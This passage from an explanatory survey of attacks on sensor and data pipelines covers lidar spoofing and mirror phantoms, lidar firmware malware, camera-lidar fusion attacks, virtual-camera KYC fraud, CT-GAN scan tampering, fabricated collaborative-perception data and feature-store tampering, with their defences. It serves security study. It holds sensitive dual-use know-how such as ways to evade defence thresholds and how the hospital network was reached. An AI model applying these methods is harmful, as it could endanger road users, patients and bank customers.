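The evidence that the attack works on the fingerprinting lidar is weaker. Beyond 50 metres, the attack clearly hid a pedestrian whom the detector would otherwise have found. Between 20 and 30 metres, where braking becomes urgent, the attack had no measurable effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result at close range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and did not fire.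 They expect better equipment to fix this but have not shown that it would.

The team also injected a false wall in front of a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour. An average of 1,016 false points appeared when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead. The attack required an older lidar with predictable timing.

### The closed-loop test

A person drove the car in the high-speed runs, so they did not test how driving software would respond. Sato and colleagues tested this with a small development vehicle driven by Autoware. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable SUV when there was no attack, but drove into it under high-frequency removal. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of an injected wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

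The vehicle travelled at no more than 5 kilometres an hour in the removal runs, to avoid damaging the test site, and at up to 15 in the injection runs. It carried the older lidar with predictable timing, and its software grouped nearby points into obstacles by a fixed rule instead of using a learned detector. A learned detector would also need the data that the attack removes. However, the collision and the 96% figure come from different lidars and software, and from very different speeds.

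Sato and colleagues consider a similar crash at high speed very likely. That is a reasonable inference for a vehicle that relies on one lidar without fingerprinting, since the pedestrian stayed hidden for long enough in the sensor test. It is much less certain for a commercial robotaxi, which the team did not test and which may have its own countermeasures.

They also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, because their spoofer could turn only from side to side. If a road rises by just 1%, a lidar 100 metres away is a metre higher than it would be on a flat road. These assumptions rule out many places, but an attacker could often choose a suitable location and could learn the lidar's height from another car of the same model. Robotaxi fleets make this height easier to learn because they run many identical cars in the same areas.

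The effort required probably limits the attack more. The spoofer cost about $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 in laboratory instruments, and Sato and colleagues describe the engineering work as substantial. A casual vandal has easier ways to stop a car, but a well-funded group that wanted to discredit a robotaxi company could carry out the attack. The team informed five lidar suppliers and eight autonomous driving companies before publication, and one carmaker asked for a delay while it investigated.

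### Recovering a jammed scene

High-frequency removal is a form of jamming that fills the affected part of the scan with random points. The gap check from 2023 would probably miss it, because it leaves no empty wedge. However, the randomness is conspicuous, and Sato and colleagues suggest that software could recognise it and slow the car down. They did not build or test this defence.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* is an attempt to recover objects hidden by jamming. A lidar records a waveform, the strength of the returning light over time, then keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. During jamming, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the waveform still contains a smaller peak from a real object, such as a pedestrian.

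The method can separate the two because many lidars fire several lasers at once and record their echoes at the same time. The attacker's beam is wider than the whole lidar, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver. Real echoes come from different surfaces and arrive at different times. Subtracting the shared pattern left some attack pulses in place and produced many false positives, so the team trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveform as background, a real echo or an attack pulse. The program then deletes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak.

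Jamming lidars in enough real traffic to train PULSAR-Net would be impractical, so the team generated artificial waveforms from existing driving recordings. The network recovered at least 82% of hidden vehicles in this artificial data. On a real lidar built with a major supplier, it recovered 92% in static scenes and 73% while driving.

The method also needs the full waveform, which most lidars discard. A typical scan in the study has up to 57,600 points, while its full waveform contains 46 million values. Carmakers could add this defence to existing cars through a software update only if the lidars already output the full waveform.

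### Electromagnetic interference and mirrors

Random timing and fingerprinting are designed to stop attackers who send false light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) instead used electromagnetic interference, which enters through the lidar's electronics. The interference could add or remove points, and even make the lidar switch itself off. Some of it affected the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition and the parts that steer its beam, which checking the returning pulses does not protect.

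The mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues avoids the checks in another way, by creating the phantom from the lidar's own pulses, which carry the correct fingerprint. The materials cost tens of dollars, and the attacker does not need to aim at a moving car or know anything about its timing.

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences on recordings of this attack. CARLO missed all 191 phantoms, as did ADoPT, which looks for points that change implausibly from one scan to the next. Another defence looks for unusually bright points, on the assumption that an attacker's laser is stronger than a real echo. It did worse than chance because mirror phantoms are unusually dark.

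MirrorGuard, the team's own defence, looks for evidence that a mirror is present. The program finds large, flat, upright surfaces in the scan and checks whether anything appears to lie behind them. A solid board blocks the lidar's view, so a point that seems to be beyond it, in the same direction, cannot be where the lidar places it. The program then checks how bright the points are. The light strikes the mirror once on the way out and once on the way back, so its power falls by the square of the mirror's reflectance:

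phantom power = reflectance² × power without the loss

A mirror that reflects 80% of the light would reduce the echo to 64%. The recorded phantoms were even darker, at 14% to 17% of their surroundings' brightness, partly because the reflected surfaces were dark. If a suspicious shape persists over several scans, MirrorGuard deletes it before the detector receives the data.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that even a perfect detector would report the phantom. The phantom's points may be indistinguishable from those of a real car, but the mirror in front of them is in the same scan. A perfect model that used the whole scene, the brightness of each point and several scans could often identify the phantom as a reflection.

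On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. The team also trained five machine learning models to do the same job. LMNet, which found the most phantom points, found 98.4% of them when its training data included the same mirror angle, but only 50% at angles outside its training range. MirrorGuard has no learned component and uses the same design settings everywhere, except for two thresholds it sets automatically for each sensor.

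To test the effect on driving, the team had Autoware drive past a mirror in a simulator. Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 attacked drives and in none of the 20 with MirrorGuard. The stops lasted less than two seconds, but when the team added a car behind, that car hit the stopping vehicle in all five attacked drives. With MirrorGuard, there were no such collisions in five drives.

The defence has several limits:

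- **Type of attack:** It covers only flat, stationary mirrors that add a phantom. A mirror can also hide an object, as in the case of the traffic cone, and MirrorGuard does not address that.
- **Speed:** It needs to observe the phantom in about four scans. In simulation it worked in every drive at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, but at 35 it missed one drive in five at two of the mirror angles. On those drives the phantom appeared in only three scans, so it also had little time to affect the car.
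- **Brightness:** When the team doubled the brightness of the phantoms, the share of points removed fell to 89.3% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation.
- **Delay:** It holds back data from suspicious directions, about 5% of a scan, until it has decided. In the simulator these data reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels about six metres in 0.73 seconds, so it might react late to a real pedestrian in one of those directions.

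All the recordings come from the original mirror attack and were made at one site, at about 8 kilometres an hour. Several researchers worked on both the attack and MirrorGuard studies. The team has not yet properly tested whether MirrorGuard would delete real objects near glass buildings and wet roads, which also reflect lidar beams.

### Malware inside the lidar

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malicious code into a lidar's firmware, the software that runs on the device. The code stays inactive until someone nearby sends it a light signal. It can then add false points, delete real ones or shut the lidar down. Random timing and fingerprinting don't stop the attack, because the code changes the data after the lidar has processed the returning pulses.

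The signal uses the two strongest echoes, which many lidars report because a laser pulse may strike the edge of one object and then a second object behind it. The attacker's device adds pulses whose spacing represents a symbol. The malicious code reads one symbol per rotation and activates when four symbols match a stored message, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The signal does not have to create a convincing object or continue during the attack, so the attacker needs far less precision than in spoofing.

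In the tests, the signal worked from about 90 metres outdoors and 45 metres indoors, including by reflection from walls and ceilings. It also reached a lidar on a car passing at up to 35 miles (56 kilometres) an hour. Hallyburton and Pajic report that every trial eventually succeeded, but they list selected examples and give no success rate for individual attempts. Outdoors, natural light occasionally activated the code. A longer message would make this rarer but take longer to send.

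They then tested the attack on a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal production software. Shutting down the lidar caused an emergency stop. False people in the vehicle's path made it swerve and eventually abandon its mission. When the code deleted the points from a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel even though its cameras were working. Each result comes from a single demonstration, and the study does not give the vehicle's speed.

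This is strong evidence of what such code could do once installed, because the vehicle's own software made the decisions, but it doesn't show that an outsider could install the code. The manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers modify the firmware in a closed test environment, and they did not exploit a weakness in its products. A real attacker would need access to a supplier, the update system or the people who maintain the sensors. Getting that access would be much harder than buying a mirror, but the attacker would need to do it only once to compromise every lidar that received the same firmware.

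Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that lidars accept only firmware with a valid digital signature and that the vehicle regularly check which code the sensor is running, but they did not test any defences. A signature shows who approved the firmware, so it would not reveal malicious code inserted before approval. Checking the point cloud is also unreliable, because the malicious code can shape its false points to match the scene. In one recording, the density of points on a false person was within 5% of that on real people nearby.

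### Attacks on vehicles in public service

None of these studies reports a lidar spoofing attack on a vehicle in public service. The researchers attacked their own sensors or vehicles in supervised tests. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, since an operator could easily mistake one for a fault. In the malware test, for example, the vehicle's health report showed only that the lidar had stopped sending data.

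## 2022 to 2026: whether a second kind of sensor stops the attack

Most of the lidar attacks described so far deceived software that detected objects from lidar alone. Many self-driving cars also carry cameras, and a laser that fools the lidar leaves the camera's picture unchanged. If the lidar data shows a car where the picture shows an empty road, the software can use the mismatch to reject the detection.

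The case for a second kind of sensor is that an attacker must then deceive two physically different devices at the same time and place. A camera records light from its surroundings, while a lidar times its own pulses, so each needs its own attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate in their 2026 survey that an attacker would have to align the two false signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian. The attacker also needs to know roughly how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other, and must keep adjusting both signals as the car moves. Projecting a false image that drivers won't notice is also difficult, because car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, and a beam strong enough to get through may saturate the picture instead of forming a recognisable shape.

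This protection covers only what both sensors can measure. A lidar can check whether a pedestrian has a solid body, but not whether a traffic light is red.

### Early and late fusion

In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their results. It projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera's picture and measures how well it fits the camera's box:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

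Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 80 high, but one is 50 pixels to the side of the other. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as different objects. It then needs a rule for objects that only one sensor has detected.

*Early fusion* combines camera and lidar data before detecting objects. The software matches each lidar point to a camera pixel and attaches that pixel's visual information to the point. One neural network then detects objects from the combined data. If the camera and lidar data conflict, the outcome depends on how the network learned to weigh them, because there are no separate detections for an explicit rule to compare.

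Other designs lie between these two. Some combine features that separate networks extract from each sensor's data. Others first detect an object in the camera image, then use the lidar points in that direction to find its exact position.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether fusion stops ordinary lidar spoofing. The researchers inserted up to 200 false points into recorded scans, using fragments of hidden cars. These fragments had fooled lidar-only detectors more than 80% of the time in 2020. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion programs. EPNet was the exception, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is good evidence that fusion blocks a phantom car on an otherwise empty stretch of road.

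### False points in line with a real car

The same study found a way around this protection. A single camera measures the direction of an object but not its distance. The horizontal position of a point in the picture is:

position = focal length × sideways offset / distance

A point 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right therefore falls on the same pixel as a point 28 metres ahead and 1.4 metres to the right. The camera's box around a car corresponds to a pyramid of space that widens with distance, called a *frustum* when its tip is cut off. Any lidar point in that pyramid falls inside the box.

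In the *frustum attack*, the attacker places false points in front of or behind a real vehicle, as seen from the victim's car. The camera detects a vehicle in that direction, which appears to confirm the false points, and a late-fusion check may also accept them. If a real car is 25 metres away and a phantom of the same size is seven metres behind it, the phantom's box in the camera image is about 78% as wide and as high as the real car's, which gives an overlap of roughly 0.6.

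Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on the KITTI driving recordings. They tested three lidar-only detectors and the four fusion programs, targeting each vehicle that a program had correctly detected. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them between 10 metres in front of the target and 30 metres behind it. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car.

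At least one combination of point count and distance created a false object for nearly 100% of the targets 15 to 40 metres away. The smallest number of points that worked averaged below 20 for nearly all the programs. At 35 metres, a suitable combination could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every program except EPNet. In one example, 20 points placed seven metres behind a car made a fusion program report the car at the false position, although the car itself had returned 238 points.

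These figures count a target as vulnerable if any combination worked, so they overstate the chance of success for an attacker who chooses one combination in advance. They do show that more than one design had the weakness. A perfect model would do better in many of these cases. In the example, it would not discard the 238 genuine points in favour of 20 scattered ones.

The attack also evaded defences built for isolated phantoms. CARLO, which looks for beams passing through a reported car, missed at least 92% of the attacks because the real car had already blocked most of the beams that would have passed through a phantom behind it. An attacker could also make CARLO reject real cars by placing random points behind them, as if beams had passed through. With 200 points, CARLO rejected more than 40% of cars at 50 metres. Shadow-Catcher, which checks whether an object casts a plausible shadow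 in the point cloud, stopped more frustum attacks on some programs but rejected most real objects.

A false detection in one scan may not affect driving, so the team also attacked a tracker, the software that follows objects over time. At a simulated intersection, they moved a cluster of 65 points towards the victim over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false positions and predicted a collision about a second later. In a highway scenario, five false positions over one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up the victim's car, although the car ahead had not changed speed.

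The evidence from complete driving software is narrower. The team recorded a simulated drive, added false points to the recording and ran Apollo on it. Apollo's camera detector still recognised the real car, but the software detected a new object nearby and triggered emergency braking. The team then replayed the braking commands in the simulator. They also wanted to test false points behind a car, but Apollo's ability to make evasive manoeuvres was too limited.

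In a physical test, a spoofer behind a parked car placed false lidar points at chosen distances in line with the car. The team repeated the test with the target car moving, but the spoofer and the victim's lidar stayed still. The lidar was an older model, and the random pulse timing in newer ones would probably prevent such precise placement.

Miroslav Pajic, who led the research, did not think roadside attacks on ordinary cars were very likely. According to the Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), he worried more about military vehicles, and about hackers who might create the false points in software and attack many cars at once.

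### Phantoms in both sensors

The frustum attack relies on a real object in the camera's picture. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) examined an attacker who instead creates a false object in both sensors' data. In their scenario, an infrared projector produces the shape of a person or car in the camera's picture, while a second device adds matching points to the lidar scan.

They edited 400 recorded KITTI scenes instead of building either device. They pasted an image of a pedestrian or car into each picture and added a cluster of lidar points at the corresponding position, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then ran a detection program based on PointPillars on the edited scenes. An attack succeeded if the program reported the right kind of object at the intended position with a confidence above 0.5.

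| False object | Scenes | Successes | Success rate | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan call the confidence scores alarmingly high, which seems fair for cars but not for pedestrians. Only detections above 0.5 counted as successes, so the average had to be above 0.5.

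More seriously, the study does not show how much the false image contributed. PointPillars was designed to detect objects from lidar points, and false points alone had usually fooled it in the 2020 tests. Khan and Hasan describe their version as a fusion program but report no trial of the false points without the image. If the points alone had succeeded almost as often, the study would mainly confirm that PointPillars accepts false lidar points. A low success rate without the image would have been strong evidence that the matching image defeated the fusion.

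The study therefore supports only the conclusion that this program usually accepts a phantom when the data from both sensors are already false and well aligned. It does not test whether an attacker could produce those data from the roadside, or whether the phantom would persist through tracking and make a car brake.

An attacker might avoid the synchronisation problem by using one physical object. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite a 2024 study of objects designed to interfere with a camera, lidar and radar at once. Such an object is in the same place for every sensor, but the attacker has to design a shape or surface that fools all the detectors, which generally requires some knowledge of them.

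Few researchers have tested attacks on sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan selected 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception, dated 2019 to 2025, from 124 candidate papers. Seven attacked fusion, including FusionRipper, which targets the car's estimate of its position rather than its detection of objects. The survey lists only four studies that coordinated attacks on several sensors. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather and light. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

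The survey demonstrates a combined camera and lidar attack of its own, but only by simulating a single example with the same method as *Cross-Modal Phantom*. The program gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the scene 0.43. Khan and Hasan worked on both studies, so the demonstration adds little independent evidence.

### When the sensors disagree

Fusion software that detects a conflict between sensors still needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, and their errors are independent. If the software accepts only pedestrians that both sensors detect, it misses 9.75% of them. If it accepts any pedestrian that either sensor detects, it misses only 0.25%, but it also accepts every phantom pedestrian that either sensor reports. The table shows how some rules respond to an attack on one sensor.

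| Rule | False object in one sensor | Real object hidden from one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Require both sensors to detect it | Ignores the phantom | May hit the object |
| Accept a detection from either | Brakes for the phantom | Brakes for the object |
| Always trust the lidar | Brakes if the phantom is in the lidar data | May hit the object if the attack is on the lidar |
| Slow down or stop after any conflict | Slows or stops unnecessarily | Slows or stops |

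A system can rely on the wrong sensor even without an attack. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera with radar. In one simulation, a cyclist moved into the car's lane 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera software missed the cyclist. Openpilot treated the road ahead as clear unless the camera software was more than 50% confident that it had detected a vehicle, with an exception for close objects at low speed. It therefore ignored the radar, and the car hit the cyclist.

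The team found more than 150 crashes of this kind. To confirm the cause, they repeated each simulation with a fusion rule that always chose the sensor reading closest to the truth, and counted only the crashes that this prevented. No real car could use this rule, because it requires already knowing the truth. The total also does not measure how often such crashes would happen on the road, because a search program had looked for dangerous situations.

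Systems that combine a camera with lidar often rely more on the lidar because it measures distance directly. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that large errors in the camera's detections barely affected one fusion tracker, while half-metre errors in the lidar's detections badly degraded it, so attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety. But when they altered only the lidar data in a simulator, a car using Apollo's camera-lidar fusion braked for a nonexistent object in one test and hit a stopped car in another. The military test vehicle that drove into a traffic barrel in 2026 also had working cameras.

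The way a tracker builds confidence can make this problem worse. A typical tracker keeps a score for each object, which rises when a sensor detects the object and falls when a sensor misses it:

change after a miss = log(1 − P)

P is the probability that the sensor would have detected a real object. If P is 0.8 for the camera, each camera miss lowers the score by about 1.6. If each lidar detection adds 2, a phantom that only the lidar detects still gains about 0.4 per round. A phantom that starts at even odds reaches a score of about 4 after ten rounds, which corresponds to a 98% probability that the object is real.

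Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping a separate score for each sensor. In this example, the lidar's score would be 20 and the camera's −16, and the software would reject the object because the scores differ so much. In tests on recorded drives, this method reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to under 20%. It does not reliably stop the frustum attack, because the camera detects a real vehicle in the same direction.

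Their other defence also uses the camera picture to estimate each object's distance, based on clues such as its apparent size. It tracks objects separately for each sensor and then compares their positions in three dimensions, so a phantom several metres behind a real car no longer matches. Safety-critical incidents fell to under 5% across the attacks tested. However, the defence missed somewhat more real objects even without an attack.

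Neither defence can distinguish a fake object in one sensor's data from a real object that an attacker has removed from the other's. When the sensors disagree, both defences treat the object as fake and delete it. This reduces unnecessary braking, but the car may fail to detect a real obstacle, which is usually the more dangerous error.

Ordinary conditions cause the same ambiguity. Yahia and colleagues point out that in low light a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects clearly, and a simple consistency check would discard the obstacle. They suggest adding a thermal camera, which would show only the background temperature where a mirror creates a phantom car. But a real obstacle at the same temperature as its surroundings might fail that check too. Two lidars in different positions could also help, because a mirror would not create the same phantom for both.

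According to the Pratt School of Engineering, Pajic suggested using stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. This would make the frustum attack harder, but Hallyburton warned in 2022 that no software had been sufficiently validated to decide whether stereo and lidar data agree, or what to do if they don't.

Software can also look for inconsistencies over time. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) detected more than 85% of spoofed objects in recorded data this way, with a false alarm rate below 10%. It failed against mirror phantoms in the MirrorGuard tests, probably because a reflection can move as consistently as a real object.

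When the sensors disagree, a car can slow down while its software gathers more data, so it doesn't have to choose immediately which sensor to trust. This is safer than deleting the object, especially if the car still has room to stop. But an attacker could delay a car by disturbing just one sensor, and a sudden stop in fast traffic could cause a rear-end collision. The best response therefore depends on the car's speed, its distance from the possible obstacle and the traffic around it.

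Outside researchers know little about how commercial robotaxis make this decision because academics generally lack access to the vehicles' fusion logic, as Khan, Islam and Hasan note. Apollo and Openpilot are easier to study because their code is public, but their failures may not carry over to a robotaxi with different sensors and rules for resolving conflicts.

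## 2018 to 2026: data changed between the sensor and the model

An attacker who can edit data after the sensors record them does not need a separate physical attack on each sensor, because software can edit pictures and point clouds equally well. These edits can also be more exact than the false points a laser creates. However, the attacker needs access to a phone, a hospital network, a database or another vehicle.

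### A replaced camera feed

Many online services check a customer's identity through their phone camera. A face recognition model compares the picture with a photo on file, and a *liveness check* looks for signs of a living person, such as blinking. Both receive their images from the phone's software, and a program called a virtual camera can replace the real images with others.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) describes how two people in China used this method for tax fraud from 2018. They bought personal details and high-definition face photos on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names in a government tax system. Software turned the still photos into videos with realistic effects such as blinking. Modified phones then passed the videos to the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service as if they had come from the camera. Once the service had accepted the false identities,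 the pair sent invoices from a shell company through the tax system and collected $77 million.

This was a real crime with large losses, so it is stronger evidence of danger than most of the vehicle experiments. The videos showed the victims' faces, so even a perfect face matcher would have accepted them. A perfect liveness check might have detected flaws in the animation. MITRE recommends software that looks for such flaws, including unnatural facial movements and errors in individual pixels. But better fakes have fewer flaws, and a genuine recording of the victim would have none, so the pixels alone cannot prove that a picture came from the phone's camera a moment ago.

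In December 2025, SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* reported a newer version of the attack, aimed at the "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks that banks carry out on new clients. Staff at iProov, a biometrics company, combined widely available face-swap tools with virtual camera software. They passed the liveness check in a test environment and completed the verification under a false identity. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the attack bypasses the physical camera, unlike the older trick of holding a photo or mask up to the lens.

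The test suggests that the method no longer needs specialist tools. The evidence for a rise in real cases of camera-feed fraud in 2025 and 2026 is thin, because a company's test cannot measure how many criminals use a technique, and iProov has a commercial interest in the threat.

### Altered CT scans

A CT scanner combines X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional image of the body. The scanner's workstation sends the image over the hospital network to an archive, where radiologists open it. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues showed that an attacker on this network could add or remove signs of lung cancer before anyone examined the scan.

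The researchers first tested whether they could get access, with a hospital's permission but without warning its radiology staff. One night they waited for cleaners to open the doors, then connected a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network and hid it under a floor panel. This took 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

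When the team scanned a medical dummy, the workstation sent the image over the network twice, once without encryption and once using an encryption protocol, though the contents were still readable. Within ten minutes the team had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

To alter scans convincingly, the team used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network filled in a missing piece of a scan, while the other tried to tell the result from real tissue. For each alteration, the team's program cut out a small cube of the scan, blanked its centre and had the first network fill the gap. The team trained one version on large nodules to add cancer and another on tiny harmless ones to remove it.

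It mattered that the filling matched the surrounding tissue. When the team simply pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fakes, but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake.

Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The team ran the same scans through a lung cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

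| Scans | Radiologists' diagnoses | Screening model's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, without cancer | 30 of 30 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Genuine, with cancer | 29 of 30 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 wrong | 30 of 30 wrong |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 wrong | 26 of 30 wrong |

Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled the model completely, but their detailed results show that the model still detected cancer in four patients after the attack had removed it from their scans. The radiologists judged that about a third of the false cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

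In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack when they examined 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed, though each figure is based on only 15 diagnoses.

The model failed on the same scans as the experts, so the attack did not depend on a weakness specific to the model. If an attacker replaces a tumour with convincing healthy tissue, even a perfect diagnostic model will miss it. A program built to detect forgeries might find traces of the editing, but one existing method, which looks for a camera's characteristic noise, did not work on the altered CT scans without adaptation.

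The study did not test the whole attack on a patient. The hospital test used a dummy, and the radiologists worked with altered scans from a public research collection. A doctor with an earlier scan or other test results might notice that they contradict the altered scan.

A 2019 study cannot show whether hospital links are better protected now. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the research team at the time that its hospitals did not encrypt traffic on these links because it was not common practice. Some older equipment could not support encryption. The standard file format for medical images already allowed digital signatures, but the team had not seen a hospital archive use them. Any improvement since then has depended on hospitals and suppliers adopting remedies that already existed. Adoption may be slow, because CT scanners rarely receive software updates.

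### False data from another vehicle

A car's sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but an oncoming car may have a clear view. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles send each other sensor data so that each can detect more than its own sensors allow. They may share raw point clouds, the boxes around objects they have detected, or *feature maps*, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates from a scan. The receiving car merges this data with its own.

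In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls one participating vehicle and sends false data to the others. If the vehicles share boxes, the attacker can send a false box. If they share point clouds, the attacker calculates where a lidar's beams would strike an imaginary car and which surfaces the car would hide. The resulting data are consistent with the physical rules that defences such as CARLO check.

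The false data also have to arrive on time, so the attacker prepares each false scan from the previous one and adjusts it for the short time that has passed. In simulated traffic, every version of the attack succeeded in adding or removing objects more than 86% of the time. The team also tested the attacks with three real vehicles running Apollo and reports that the attacks could cause collisions and emergency braking.

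Encrypting or signing the messages does not help, because the attacker's vehicle is a legitimate member of the group. It falsifies the data before signing the messages with a valid identity.

The team's defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), relies on the other vehicles instead. Each one shares a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. If a reported car stands on ground that another vehicle has marked as free, CAD raises an alarm. It detected 91.5% of the attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%, but it needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the affected spot.

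Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found a way past this check by shifting real cars slightly instead of inventing them. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, to allow for ordinary errors. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres of free ground. Moving a real car of that size half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only:

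4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres

A small shift can still make the victim brake, as a medium-range lidar phantom can, because the prediction software extrapolates the apparent motion. If a car appears to drift half a metre sideways in half a second, or one metre per second, the software predicts that it will move three metres over three seconds, roughly into the next lane.

In tests on systems that share feature maps, the attack shifted the detected car as intended in 75–94% of single scans. In closed-loop simulation, making a car appear to move into the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and making an approaching car appear to move away increased the collision risk in 40%.

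Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. Defences that examine the whole feature map did poorly because the attack altered only about 50 of the map's 140,000 locations. The team's defence, which focuses on the objects that affect driving decisions, detected 58–84% with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to every scan, ten scans a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds, which is too often for an automatic emergency stop.

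These attacks on feature maps also exploit the neural network. Participating vehicles usually run the same model, so the attacker can tune the false numbers to it. A better network might resist these attacks, but it would not stop a false box or a physically realistic point cloud for a place that no other vehicle can observe.

A car can also choose whose data to use. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a defence called ROBOSAC, in which the car combines its data with those of random groups of neighbours and looks for a group whose results agree with its own perception. In *SafeCoop*'s (2025) tests, removing malicious messages consistently restored much of the driving performance lost to the attacks. Ignoring every neighbour would stop the attack completely, but the car would no longer be warned about the pedestrian behind the lorry.

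### How a feature store feeds a model

An attacker has more time to change data in storage than data in transit. A feature store, for example, holds prepared values called *features*, such as the number of payments a customer has made in the last minute, which would be slow to calculate from raw records for every decision.

*Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) explains that a feature store usually consists of two databases. The offline one holds historical values for training, and the online one quickly supplies current values to the deployed model. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* that using the same store for experiments, retraining and live decisions gives the deployed model features that match the ones it learned from.

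Several people and programs need permission to write to the feature store. Engineers define the features, scheduled jobs calculate and load them, and administrators maintain the databases. An attacker could take over any of their accounts, or write to the store without one if it does not check who is writing.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector uses one feature, f, which is 1 if a payment follows a burst of unusual spending and 0 if it does not. The model calculates:

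fraud score = sigmoid(−2 + 3f)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. The bank blocks payments that score above 0.5.

| Stored value of f | −2 + 3f | Fraud score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| 0.6 (overwritten) | −0.2 | 0.45 | Passes |
| 0 (overwritten) | −2 | 0.12 | Passes |

If f can take values between 0 and 1, the attacker only has to reduce it below two-thirds. The model calculates the correct score for the value it receives, and even a perfect model with no other input would let the payment through. The attacker could also block an honest customer's account by changing f from 0 to 1.

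Quality checks don't catch the false value because it is an ordinary value. *Managing ML Pipelines* lists typical checks, such as how recent the values are, how many are missing and how closely features are related. A recent 0 in a column of zeros and ones passes all of them.

Some systems also monitor *drift*, a gradual change in the overall distribution of values. *Drifter* (2023) compared nine existing products from their public documentation and found drift detection in only one, Google's Vertex AI. Drift detection would help little here, because changing one customer's value among a million moves the average by at most one millionth. It is better suited to catching an attacker who changes thousands of records at once.

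Even an honest feature store can supply the wrong value because it takes time to update. In *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026), the greatest age of a stored value is:

maximum age = delay in receiving events + time between updates + delay in reading

One feature in the study tracked a customer's movements over ten minutes. It had a receiving delay of 15 seconds and was updated every 10 seconds, so a decision could rest on information more than 25 seconds old. A fraudster who made several payments within that time might finish before the stored value changed. An attacker who slowed the stream of events would lengthen that time without writing any false values.

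Rajula's first version of the test system failed in this way. It updated a feature only when a new event arrived, so when events stopped, the stored value grew older without limit. Rajula writes that in such failures the pipeline reports success and only the decision is wrong.

### Weaknesses in a real feature store

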